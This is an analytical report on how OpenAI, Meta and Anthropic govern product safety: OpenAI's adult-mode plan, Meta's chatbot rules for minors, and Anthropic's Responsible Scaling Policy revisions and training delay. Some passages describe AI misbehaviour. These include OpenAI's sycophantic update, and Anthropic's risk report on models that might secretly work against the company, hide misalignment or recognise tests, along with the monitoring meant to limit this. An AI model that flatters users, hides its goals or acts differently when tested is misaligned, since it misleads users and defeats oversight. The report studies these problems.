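OpenAI's promise to block launches matters most, because the company had previously used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to track progress. But it did not explain who would decide whether to block a launch or how serious a tester's objection would have to be, so an executive who likes a trial's results can still judge the objection too weak. The sycophancy tests are easier to enforce because they produce a score, but they only protect against a problem OpenAI has already had.

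### The plan for an adult mode

On 14 October 2025 OpenAI introduced a council of outside specialists in psychology, psychiatry and child development to advise it on healthy uses of ChatGPT. The council's role was only advisory, and the company wrote in *Expert Council on Well-Being and AI* (2025), "We remain responsible for the decisions we make." OpenAI had earlier consulted some members informally about parental controls, and they helped it choose which controls to build first and how to word alerts to parents.

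Hours later, Altman announced on X that ChatGPT would allow erotica for verified adults, without warning his staff first. When critics objected, he replied that OpenAI was "not the elected moral police of the world" and compared the plan to age limits on films, Fortune (2025) reported. He also suggested that erotic content would increase growth and revenue, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in The Decoder's *OpenAI's own wellbeing advisors warned against erotic mode*. The company planned to launch the feature in December, then postponed it to early 2026.

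OpenAI briefed the council on the plan in January 2026, and its members unanimously objected. They argued that users could become emotionally dependent on the chatbot and that minors would get around the age checks. Some ChatGPT users had killed themselves after forming intense bonds with it, and one member feared that the feature could turn the chatbot into a "sexy suicide coach". By then OpenAI had made clear to the members that it would go ahead. Like Axon with its school drone, OpenAI asked for advice on a plan that its chief executive had already made public, although its advisers had months rather than two days before the expected launch.

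Employees also had concerns, including compulsive use and a drift towards more extreme content. Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president whose team wrote the rules for how people may use OpenAI's products, opposed the feature. OpenAI fired her in early January, after a leave of absence, alleging that she had discriminated against a male employee because of his sex. She called the allegation "absolutely false". OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with any issue she had raised, according to Futurism's summary of the Journal's reporting. The timing suggests a possible link to her opposition but doesn't establish one, and neither side has made public the evidence that would settle why she was fired. Another senior employee told the Financial Times that he had left over the feature.

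The opponents could point to the error rate of OpenAI's age checks. OpenAI estimated users' ages from their behaviour in ChatGPT, and at one point its system classed about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million under-18s using ChatGPT each week, that would misclassify about 12 million of them, though not all would have looked for erotic content. OpenAI replied that its system met industry standards and that no such system could be foolproof, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. Later reports still put the error rate above 10 per cent.

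A stricter setting would have let fewer minors through but inconvenienced more adults. ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users, perhaps 800 million of them adults and 100 million minors. If a stricter setting missed 3 per cent of minors and mistook 8 per cent of adults for minors (both figures are invented), three million minors would still get in and 64 million adults would have to prove their age. OpenAI could choose which error to reduce, but reducing both would require a better system or checking everyone's identity.

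### Why OpenAI shelved it

In early March OpenAI postponed adult mode again. A spokesperson said the company wanted to work on things that mattered to more users, such as intelligence and personality, and still intended to release the feature (Engadget's *OpenAI is reportedly pushing back the launch of its 'adult mode'*). The Journal then published its account of the council's objections. On 26 March OpenAI confirmed it had put the plan on hold indefinitely. In September Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that the feature still had no launch date.

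OpenAI gave two reasons for dropping its plans to release an adult chatbot. It wanted long-term research on erotic chats and emotional attachment, because there was not yet enough "empirical evidence", and it wanted to drop "side quests" and concentrate on productivity tools (Financial Times, cited in Engadget's *OpenAI drops plans to release an adult chatbot*). The feature was also proving hard to build, because models trained on sexual material produced scenes of bestiality and incest that were difficult to filter out.

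Investors had reasons to oppose OpenAI's planned erotic chatbot. Some asked why the company would risk its reputation for a product with "relatively small upside" (The Next Web, *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt*, 2026). Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, had just generated sexual images of children, which showed investors what could go wrong (Axios, *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution*, 2026). OpenAI also faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths, and the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the effects of chatbots on children (AFP, *OpenAI shelves plans for erotic chatbot*, 2026).

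OpenAI closed its video app, Sora, in the same week and scaled back shopping in ChatGPT. It also seemed to be preparing to sell shares to the public. Gus Hurwitz, a technology policy scholar at the University of Pennsylvania, told Axios for *What OpenAI's erotica retreat really means* (2026) that he would look at the retreat first as "simply a pure business decision". He was judging from outside the company, but the closure of Sora fits his reading, because OpenAI had received no unanimous advice to close it on grounds of well-being, as far as the reporting shows.

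The council probably deserves some credit, though how much is unclear. OpenAI kept working on the feature for about two months after the January meeting, so the advice did not directly stop it. The company's wish to study emotional attachment closely matches the council's warning, which could mean that the council persuaded it or that it needed a respectable reason for a commercial retreat. The advisers may also have had more influence through the newspaper than in the meeting, because investors would probably remember the phrase "sexy suicide coach".

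### Time, measurement and publicity

The GPT-4o testers were short of time, but a deadline does not explain the sycophantic update, because OpenAI had announced no date for it and could have asked for more tests. The repeated delays to the adult mode do seem to have mattered, because they gave engineers time to discover how badly the filters worked and investors time to lose interest.

OpenAI also treated missing evidence in opposite ways. In April 2025 it launched with no measure of sycophancy, whereas in March 2026 it cited a lack of evidence about erotic chats as a reason to wait. It may have learned from the earlier mistake, since it had promised to take concerns seriously before it could measure them. But the commercial case for launching was also weaker. The 2025 trial had shown that users kept coming back, while by March 2026 some investors doubted that the adult mode would earn much.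 The council's worry about emotional dependence was no better measured than the testers' worry about tone had been, but the age-check figures supported the separate objection about minors.

A public announcement may make a launch harder to stop, but it also gives people outside the company time to object. OpenAI kept to its date for GPT-4o, but it abandoned the adult mode five months after Altman had publicly committed to it. Child-safety campaigners, reporters and investors had those five months to object. OpenAI went ahead with the April 2025 update without announcing it beforehand, so the only outsiders who had a chance to object were the small group of users in the trial, who mostly seemed to like it.

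## Meta's automated risk reviews and chatbot rules

News broke in May 2025 that Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, planned to let software do most of its reviews of new features. In August, rules that allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children became public. People, not software, had written those rules, and Meta's lawyers, policy staff, engineers and chief ethicist had approved them.

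### Human review before launch

Since 2012, an agreement with the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has required Meta to review product updates for privacy, according to TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec*. The agreement followed a settlement over Meta's handling of users' data. Meta says it has invested more than $8 billion in its privacy programme.

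The reviews also came to cover harms that have little to do with privacy, such as harm to minors and the spread of misleading or toxic content. NPR's *Meta plans to replace humans with AI* (2025) reported that until recently people did almost all of this work, and a feature could not reach users until risk assessors had cleared it. This gave the assessors something close to the power to decide whether a feature launched. But the federal agreement was about privacy, so Meta was probably freer to change how it reviewed other risks.

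### The questionnaire and the instant decision

NPR, the American public radio network, obtained internal documents showing that Meta would soon automate up to 90 per cent of its risk assessments. An AI system would approve most changes, including critical updates to the company's algorithms, new safety features and new ways of sharing content.

Under the new procedure, a product team fills in a questionnaire about its project. According to a summary on the investment site TipRanks, the team then gets what Meta calls an "instant decision", which lists the risks the AI identified and the requirements the feature must meet before launch. The team itself confirms that it has met the requirements.

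Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". The documents, however, listed AI safety and risks to young people among the areas for automation. The two accounts are compatible, because a change to an app for teenagers can be as minor as moving a button. Katie Harbath, a former Facebook public policy employee, told NPR that a company that wants both speed and quality will need more AI, because people can only do so much in the time, but that people must also check the systems. Another former executive thought Meta was "creating higher risks".

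Harbath's argument can hold even if the software fails to send some dangerous changes to experts. In an invented example, a company makes 10,000 changes a year, of which 100 carry a serious risk. Its experts review every change in a hurry and catch 60 of the 100. The company then automates 90 per cent of its reviews, and the software catches no serious risks by itself. The experts now have 1,000 cases and ten times as long for each, and they catch nine in ten of the serious risks that reach them. If the software sends them 80 of the 100 dangerous changes, they catch 72, and the new system is safer than the old one. If it sends them only 50, they catch 45. On these assumptions, automation is an improvement if more than two thirds of the dangerous changes reach an expert.

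Whether an expert reviews a risky project at Meta depends heavily on the questionnaire, and the people who fill it in want to launch the feature. A team that has not noticed a risk will not describe it, so the software has little information about it and no expert sees the case. Microsoft also relies on its teams to report risky projects, but specialists then examine what they report. At Meta, a team whose project counts as low-risk describes the project and later certifies its own fixes.

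Meta has also written that language models are starting to outperform people in "select policy areas" (quoted in The Decoder's *Meta plans to automate 90% of its internal risk and data protection*). That may well be right, and models have improved a great deal since. But the main reason to have a person review a new product is to notice dangers that no policy covers, which is a different job from applying a policy. Products in the European Union stayed under a separate review process. Comparing the two processes would be useful if Meta published how many problems each one caught.

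### The chatbot standards

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", which set the rules for Meta AI, the company's assistant, and for the chatbots on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram. According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including its chief ethicist, had approved it (Reuters, republished by Global News).

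The standards ran to more than 200 pages and defined what staff and contractors should accept from a chatbot when building and training one, as Dawn's *Meta's AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* explained. Training involves judging huge numbers of answers, and developers need such a document so that different people judge the same answer the same way. The standards set the limits of what was allowed, which the document distinguished from what was "ideal or even preferable", according to Gizmodo, so an answer that would have embarrassed Meta could still pass.

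The standards allowed a chatbot to engage a child in "romantic or sensual" conversation and to describe a child's attractiveness. They did not allow it to describe sexual actions to a child during role-play, as *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails* noted. They also let chatbots write statements demeaning people because of their race, and give false information if it came with a disclaimer.

Meta confirmed the document was genuine. After Reuters asked about it, the company removed the passages on flirting and romantic role-play with children. It called the examples "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said its policies prohibited content that sexualises children. It did not comment on the passage about race, according to PC Gamer.

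The word "erroneous" suggests a slip, which is hard to reconcile with the rules as written. Whoever wrote them had thought about chatbots talking to children and had distinguished sexual acts from romance. The passage could still have been an error of judgement, or a conflict with a broader policy that nobody noticed. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office called its inclusion "inexplicable" and pointed out that the standards repeatedly used examples involving children, although Meta supposedly bars them from its platforms.

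### Why several approvals may add little

Approval by lawyers, policy staff, engineers and an ethicist provides little assurance if none of them is looking for the problem. Four independent reviewers who each had an even chance of catching a bad passage would all miss it only about one time in 16, but reviewers who aren't looking for the problem are less likely to catch it.

Meta has not explained what it asked each approver to check, so this is a guess at how the rule was approved. A lawyer would ask whether a rule exposes the company to a lawsuit, and an engineer would ask whether contractors could apply it consistently. The policy staff might compare it with what other companies allow. "Romance is acceptable, sexual acts are not" could pass all three checks because it is clear and easy to apply. The ethicist's approval is harder to explain, since someone in that job should have asked whether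 a chatbot ought to flirt with a child at all. But a reviewer who gets 200 pages of detailed examples, already approved by other departments, may look for examples that break the rule without questioning the rule itself.

If so, Meta had narrowed the review without anyone deciding to. It would have been useful to give one approver a specific question, such as what a parent would object to in these conversations, and the power to hold the document until someone answered it. Adding more approvers would not have helped much.

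This failure could also make automated review worse, although automation did not cause it. Software that checks a chatbot against written standards would have approved one that flirted with children, because the standards allowed it. Human reviewers might have approved it too, but at least some would have paused when they read the conversation.

### Minors and AI companions

Court filings in New Mexico describe decisions that Meta staff objected to. The state sued Meta in December 2023, alleging that it had exposed children to sexual exploitation and misled the public about the danger. In January 2026, shortly before the trial, the attorney general's office released internal Meta emails and messages about AI companions, chatbots with a personality that users can treat as a friend or romantic partner.

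Reuters reported that, according to these documents, safety staff warned that the companions were capable of sexual interactions, but Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, still approved minors' access to them. Aaj News' *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* quotes the state's allegation that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations.

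The first of two issues in the documents was whether adults should be able to create romantic chatbot companions that were supposed to be under 18. Ravi Sinha, Meta's head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not think this was "advisable or defensible". Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to block it because it sexualised minors. The Western Journal, a conservative site, repeated these messages from the Guardian's coverage. It also quoted a summary of a February 2024 meeting in which Zuckerberg reportedly wanted to present the company's approach in terms of choice and "non-censorship".

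The second issue was what real teenagers could do with the chatbots. Zuckerberg did not want teenagers to have "explicit" conversations with them, but he rejected parental controls, according to Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots*. One employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for a control to let parents turn the AI off, and that the leaders of the generative AI group had pushed back.

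Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, accused the attorney general of "cherry-picking documents to paint a flawed and inaccurate picture". The state did choose which messages to highlight, and a colleague's summary of a meeting is weaker evidence of Zuckerberg's views than an email from him would be. Zuckerberg also opposed explicit conversations with minors, so his position was less extreme than some headlines suggested. But in his reported reply, Stone did not deny that the staff gave this advice, and the messages come from the people whose job was to give it.

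Meta's child-safety staff wanted parents to be able to turn the companions off, a smaller request than cancelling them or delaying them for months. The refusal is the most telling part because reviewers at other companies have usually obtained safeguards of that size, even when they could not stop a product. Microsoft's reviewers, for example, obtained limits on who could buy its synthetic voice. If the filings are accurate, Meta's staff had found the right problem and proposed a modest remedy, and executives overruled them.

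Zuckerberg's reported position also resembles the chatbot standards, which banned explicit material but allowed romance. No published document connects the two, but if the approvers knew his position, they had less reason to reconsider the issue.

### The New Mexico judgment

The case went to trial in two stages. In March 2026 a jury found that Meta had violated the state's consumer protection law 75,000 times and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, or $375 million. On 6 August Judge Bryan Biedscheid ruled that Facebook and Instagram were a public nuisance and ordered Meta to pay another $567 million towards treatment and prevention, according to PPC Land (2026). The $942 million total is less than six days' profit for Meta, which made about $60 billion in 2025, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026).

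Chatbots were a small part of the case decided in the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026). Judge Biedscheid relied on testimony from Brian Levine, an expert in online child exploitation, that adults and adolescents could misuse Meta's chatbots for sexualised conversations. The judge ordered Meta to prevent New Mexico users under 18 from having romantic or sexualised interactions with the chatbots, and to stop adults in the state from using them to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

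He harshly criticised Meta's defence. The company knew more than most about how teenagers behave online and had spent much of the trial explaining how often they get round its safety tools, yet it "expressed exasperated surprise" that people did not use the chatbots as instructed. He found that such misuse was foreseeable and even "reasonably expected".

The judge refused the state's request for an independent Child Safety Monitor. He compared Meta's platforms to a polluting factory, whose owner a court can order to clean up the pollution. In that comparison, the proposed monitor would also have chosen which pollutants to test for, set the acceptable levels and made the owner manufacture something else. Meta must instead report on its compliance to the court and the state twice a year for five years. During that time it may not weaken the minimum protections for teenagers' accounts unless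 the state agrees or the court allows it. A company's own safety framework rarely has this kind of protection, since the company can usually rewrite it.

The judge also ordered Meta to have a person check every report of new child abuse material involving New Mexico users before sending it. American companies report suspected abuse material to a national centre, which passes the reports to the police. Meta had automated this process, and a New Mexico police commander testified that officers needed a warrant before they could open about 75 per cent of its reports, the highest share for any platform, because nobody at the company had looked at the material first. He called most of the reports "junk tips". This evidence concerns abuse reports rather than product reviews, but it shows that automation can move work from a company's reviewers to other people, in this case police officers who had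 to get warrants and deal with useless tips.

### The rules after the disclosures

Meta had changed its chatbot rules well before the judgment. After the 2025 Reuters report, it updated the chatbots to block conversations with teenagers about self-harm and romance, according to The Decoder. In January 2026, days before the filings became public, it said it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters while it built a version with parental controls. Staff had asked for such controls about two years earlier.

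In April Meta said it had launched 13 safety measures in the past year, and argued that the state's demands would "infringe on parental rights" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). That concern is legitimate for some of the demands, such as mandatory proof of age, but the argument is weak for chatbots because Meta had refused to let parents switch them off.

ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) reported that the court's chatbot order applies only in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the changes, and that Meta has said it will appeal. The five-year period does not run during an appeal if Meta posts a bond. Later in August, Meta reached an $18 billion settlement with 51 other attorneys general. According to Gioino's *Meta’s $18 billion settlement leaves out the child protections* (2026), New Mexico's attorney general, Raúl Torrez, said the settlement did not go as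 far as what his state had won in court. PBS News' *Meta must pay New Mexico $25 billion, its biggest fine ever* (2026) reported that in October Meta lost a separate New Mexico case for deceiving users about privacy on Facebook, and that the $25 billion penalty was its largest ever.

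## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy, in which it promised not to train or release models unless its safeguards were adequate. It gave up much of that promise in February 2026. That November it delayed training its next model, although the new policy probably didn't require it to.

### How the 2023 policy worked

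The policy consisted of "if-then commitments", as Anthropic later described them. If a model reached a capability threshold, for example enough knowledge of biology to help someone make a dangerous weapon, Anthropic would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL). ASL-2 was the ordinary set. ASL-3 gave stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's filters.

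Anthropic's 2023 policy required it to delay a model's launch until the necessary safeguards were ready. If tests in March showed that a new model could help a chemistry graduate make a nerve agent, and the filters it needed wouldn't be ready until June, the model had to wait until June. Anthropic wanted this pressure because it expected staff to build safeguards faster if a launch depended on them. It also hoped other companies would copy the idea, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

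The policy was precise about models that were close but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it was hard to specify safeguards for models several generations away. Anthropic instead promised to write the tests for each new level by the time it had models at the level below, a commitment that lasted until March 2025.

### Who decides, and what the trust can do

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), still the latest version on 2 December, the chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the Responsible Scaling Officer make the main decisions. The officer is an employee who interprets the policy, carries it out and approves decisions about training and release. Together, the two judge whether a risk assessment is good enough and whether the company's plans can go ahead, then inform the directors. As at OpenAI, the person who runs the business also has a large part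 in deciding whether its products are safe enough.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of Anthropic's directors, is supposed to balance this. Fortune reported in October 2026 that its trustees cannot directly hold the company's stock. Since April the trust has had a right to regular briefings as well as its powers over outside reviews. Its one real decision right applies if Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by pointing to the risks that competitors create anyway, in which case both the directors and the trust must approve the risk report.

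The trust has less power over the policy itself. Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes, and the directors approve them "in consultation with" the trust. The trustees can't veto a change, but they could object to it and, in time, elect different directors.

### Changes before the first activation

Anthropic has published nine versions of the policy, five of them in 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
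|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | First thresholds and safety levels |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | More flexible tests and safeguards; longer gap between evaluations |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New thresholds for weapons and AI research; no more promise to write the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | More types of insider excluded from ASL-3 security |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite |
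| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for AI research; statement that Anthropic may pause in any circumstances |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | New powers for the trust |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | Revised threshold for new chemical and biological weapons |
| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised threshold for AI research; fewer staff entitled to unredacted risk reports |

Some early changes loosened thresholds that Anthropic was approaching. The 2023 policy required stricter safeguards, called ASL-3, for a model that could copy itself and survive on its own. Version 2.0 made this ability a "checkpoint" that only prompted more testing and faster preparation, because Anthropic had decided that the original level of this ability didn't justify ASL-3.

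The change in version 2.2 is harder to assess. The ASL-3 security standard already didn't require protection against highly sophisticated insiders working for a foreign state. On 14 May 2025, Anthropic amended a footnote to extend this exemption to all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Eight days later, it activated ASL-3 for the first time, with the release of Claude Opus 4.

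Anthropic's reason was that theft by an employee was not the main danger at this level. For biological attacks, it worried about many people getting an unguarded model, which it thought was more likely to happen through a prompt that defeats the safeguards than through stolen weights. Few employees would be capable of the theft. This reasoning is partly sound, but one successful thief could publish the weights and give everyone an unguarded model. The argument was also equally valid a year earlier, when no launch was waiting. Anthropic's changelog does not indicate whether its security would have met the wider standard on launch day, so outsiders can't tell whether the amendment fixed a badly drafted rule or let through a model that the old rule would have stopped.

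The activation is good evidence that the policy worked. To meet the new standard, Anthropic built classifiers, separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic has written that when it couldn't tell whether a model had passed a threshold, it applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution. A company that only wanted to avoid its own rule could have used that uncertainty as an excuse to wait.

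### What version 3.0 removed

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) openly describes its main change from the old policy, which committed the company to reducing the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, whatever other developers did. The new policy contains two lists. The first sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors, and the second sets out what the whole industry should do, which Anthropic "cannot commit to following" alone.

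The two lists differ most for AI that could automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that a developer of such a system make a strong argument that nobody, including thieves working for a leading state, could use it to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic itself plans to run ambitious security research projects, log all critical development work, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. These measures are useful, but Anthropic could complete them all and still fall short of its own recommendation.

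The current version requires Anthropic to delay in two situations, both involving a "highly capable" model, meaning one that crosses the threshold for automating AI research.

- If Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will "delay AI development and deployment as needed". This lasts "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead".
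- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for its safety, Anthropic will delay until its own protections are at least as good.

If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard at a reasonable cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it but won't necessarily delay.

The list leaves out the situation Anthropic seems most worried about, a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. The policy does not require a delay in that case. In April, Anthropic added to the policy that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other circumstances too, but it had always been free to do that.

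### Anthropic's reasons and the case against them

The first of Anthropic's three reasons for the rewrite was that its thresholds had turned out to be unclear. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them didn't prove that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long trial in a real laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish.

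This explains why Anthropic found it hard to persuade governments and other companies, but it is a weak reason to drop a promise to pause. By its own account, the company had applied the stricter safeguards when it was uncertain.

The second reason was that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for later models. Anthropic cited the research organisation RAND, which found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help. Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 in a way that was easy to meet, and it deserves some credit for not doing so. But the 2023 policy was written for exactly this situation. A company that has promised to stop if it can't make a model safe enough has a reason to prepare to stop when it learns that it may be unable to build the safeguards.

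The third reason is competition and the lack of regulation. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. If Anthropic stopped alone, the least careful developers would set the pace of development, and Anthropic could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models.

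This argument depends on how much a pause would increase the risk from other companies. In an invented example, three companies build equally powerful models. The careful one creates a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe each year and the others 3 per cent each, or about 7 per cent in total. If the careful company stops and nothing else changes, the total falls to about 6 per cent. But its customers and researchers may move to the other two, which may then grow faster and worry less about their reputation for safety. The pause still helps if their risk rises to 3.3 per cent each, but at 3.7 per cent each the total is about 7.4 per cent, higher than before the pause. Nobody can measure these effects with any confidence, and Anthropic earns more if people believe the higher figure.

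The most serious charge against the company is that it dropped the promise just as keeping it was about to become burdensome. The timing supports this. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed an important threshold for automating AI research, but added that "confidently ruling out this threshold is becoming increasingly difficult". It published the rewritten policy two weeks later.

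In Anthropic's defence, it changed the rule openly, gave its reasons, and did not name any model that the old rule was holding back at the time. It also wrote that the situation it feared, with one careful developer pausing while others raced ahead, "has not yet arisen". That makes the change different from secretly breaking a promise, but it doesn't fully answer the criticism. People valued the 2023 promise because it was supposed to hold even when it became difficult to keep, and Anthropic dropped it before that was tested.

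### The roadmap, the risk reports and outside review

Version 3.0 added three things to make up for the weaker promise. The first is a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals against which Anthropic grades its own progress. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* describes one completed goal. In February 2026 the company set out to become better at finding jailbreaks (prompts that defeat a model's safeguards) than all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them, and had "moderate confidence" of doing so by January 2027. It built an automated system, compared the results with those of bounties it ran between April and September, and declared the goal complete on 6 October.

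This goal is specific and meeting it was a real achievement, though the company both set the goal and assessed the result. Under the 2023 policy, a model had to wait if its safeguards were late, whereas the company only has to report a missed roadmap goal in its next risk report.

The second addition requires Anthropic to publish those reports every three to six months. In them, Anthropic must assess all its public models, and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks, and explain why it thinks the benefits justify the risks. It must also admit when a model is dangerous, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous.

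Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, assesses the danger that the company's own models might secretly work against it. It argues that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that monitoring would probably limit the damage if either judgement is wrong. It also lists ways the argument might fail, such as models recognising tests more often than Anthropic believes. The report includes a review of the assessment by Claude, which can hardly count as independent because Claude is Anthropic's own model.

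According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the evaluator METR has questioned the reports' methodology. Such questions matter more under the new policy because the quality of the argument now largely determines whether Anthropic goes ahead. Under the old policy, a fixed requirement could still provide a check on a poor assessment.

External review, the third addition, is meant to test that argument. It is required only if a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has removed so much from the public version that an outside researcher couldn't judge the conclusions. The trust can also request a review at any time. Reviewers may not have a financial interest in Anthropic or close personal ties to its staff. They may publish their criticisms as long as they protect confidential information.

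However, the reviewers usually receive the report after Amodei and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. Anthropic sends it to them within a week of giving it to the directors and the trust, and they have 30 days to comment. They can embarrass the company over a decision it has already made and may influence the next one, but they can't delay a launch. Anthropic says it wants to move the review earlier.

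Employees may be a stronger check. At least 200 of them must receive each report unredacted, and staff can flag suspected breaches anonymously. Until July, all staff with ordinary clearance were entitled to the unredacted version. Anthropic narrowed access because the company was growing and some of the information was too sensitive to share so widely.

### Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, two months after the rewrite, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at hacking, to selected organisations, which could use it to find and fix flaws in their own software. In June it released a model of the same class to the public, with safeguards that passed some requests to a weaker model. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei has since cited a four-month wait for Mythos to defend the company's record.

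In June 2026, an outside review by the research group Epoch AI found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. It was less clear how much better the model was at finding flaws in practice. The danger was real enough to justify caution, even if Anthropic restricted the model partly because "too dangerous to release" is good advertising.

The policy doesn't explain the decision well, because none of its four thresholds covers hacking. They cover two kinds of help with chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, and the automation of research. Anthropic's most expensive known act of restraint that spring was therefore a matter of judgement. That supports the company's view that it doesn't need a rigid rule to be careful, but it also means that Anthropic could have released the model in April without breaking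 any published rule.

### The threshold for automated research

In November Anthropic reached the threshold that its duties to delay depend on, at least by one of its own measures. It counts the threshold as met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed and automation is a plausible cause. Doubling means two years of progress in one, so if progress normally multiplies the effective computing power behind a model by nine each year, it would have to multiply it by 81.

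Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July version clarified that the threshold is not met if AI tools speed up research but other factors slow it down enough to keep the overall pace the same, however much of the work the AI is doing. Critics could reasonably see this as making the threshold harder to reach.

Yet *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November, in a filing for its stock market listing, Anthropic wrote that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models". A day earlier, it had published a system card stating that its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the system card is about a single model and the filing is about the company's research as a whole.

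The difference matters because the policy's duties apply to a highly capable model. Anthropic can believe that AI is about to double the speed of progress and still not have a model that triggers a delay or a mandatory outside review. Even if it had such a model, it would have to delay only if it was clearly ahead of all its competitors or if they were all demonstrably careful.

### The delay of November 2026

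On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out proposals for a law on advanced AI and described what Anthropic had already done voluntarily. News reports differed on what the company had paused. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) described a delay in training, while *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) described a pause in general release. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) described a six-week delay to the release.

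The essay describes three separate measures, and the six weeks apply only to training.

| Stage | What Anthropic did | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training of the next model | Moved the start from November to January | At least six weeks |
| General release of new frontier models | Paused it, which pushed back some launches | Until its misuse classifiers improve |
| Internal use of one frontier model | Limited it during further testing and work on monitoring | Not stated |

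Amodei wrote that the training delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve its models' alignment and the security of their weights, and was not a response to any incident. He said the company would wait longer if it wasn't satisfied by January. Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical staff from work on more capable models to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, in addition to dozens it had moved earlier.

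If, as Amodei wrote, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, a six-week delay is substantial. It would halve a three-month lead. But several things lessen its effect. Customers keep their current models. Smaller-scale research also continues, and *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that Amodei expects it to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time. Anthropic had raised $81 billion on the stock market 11 days earlier, so it could afford to wait. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that within hours OpenAI announced it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model.

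One commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, questioned whether the delay changed anything. The commenter suggested that Anthropic might just have finished pre-training a batch of models, in which case it would have spent those weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that an employee would expose it.

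Outsiders are better able to check than they would have been a year earlier. In September Anthropic promised outside evaluators permanent access to the company (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*). METR, SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have "employee-like access". They could probably find out whether a large training run was scheduled for November, but they have no power to stop one from starting early.

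The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts the strategy behind the delay more than the delay itself. Amodei calls this strategy a "race to the top", in which Anthropic shows that careful practices are possible and competitors copy them to attract staff and customers. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that this effect exists, but argues that Anthropic also makes its competitors race towards superintelligence, and that its safety standards are still far too low to make up for this. He thinks the company sometimes does the right thing against its own interests and sometimes doesn't.

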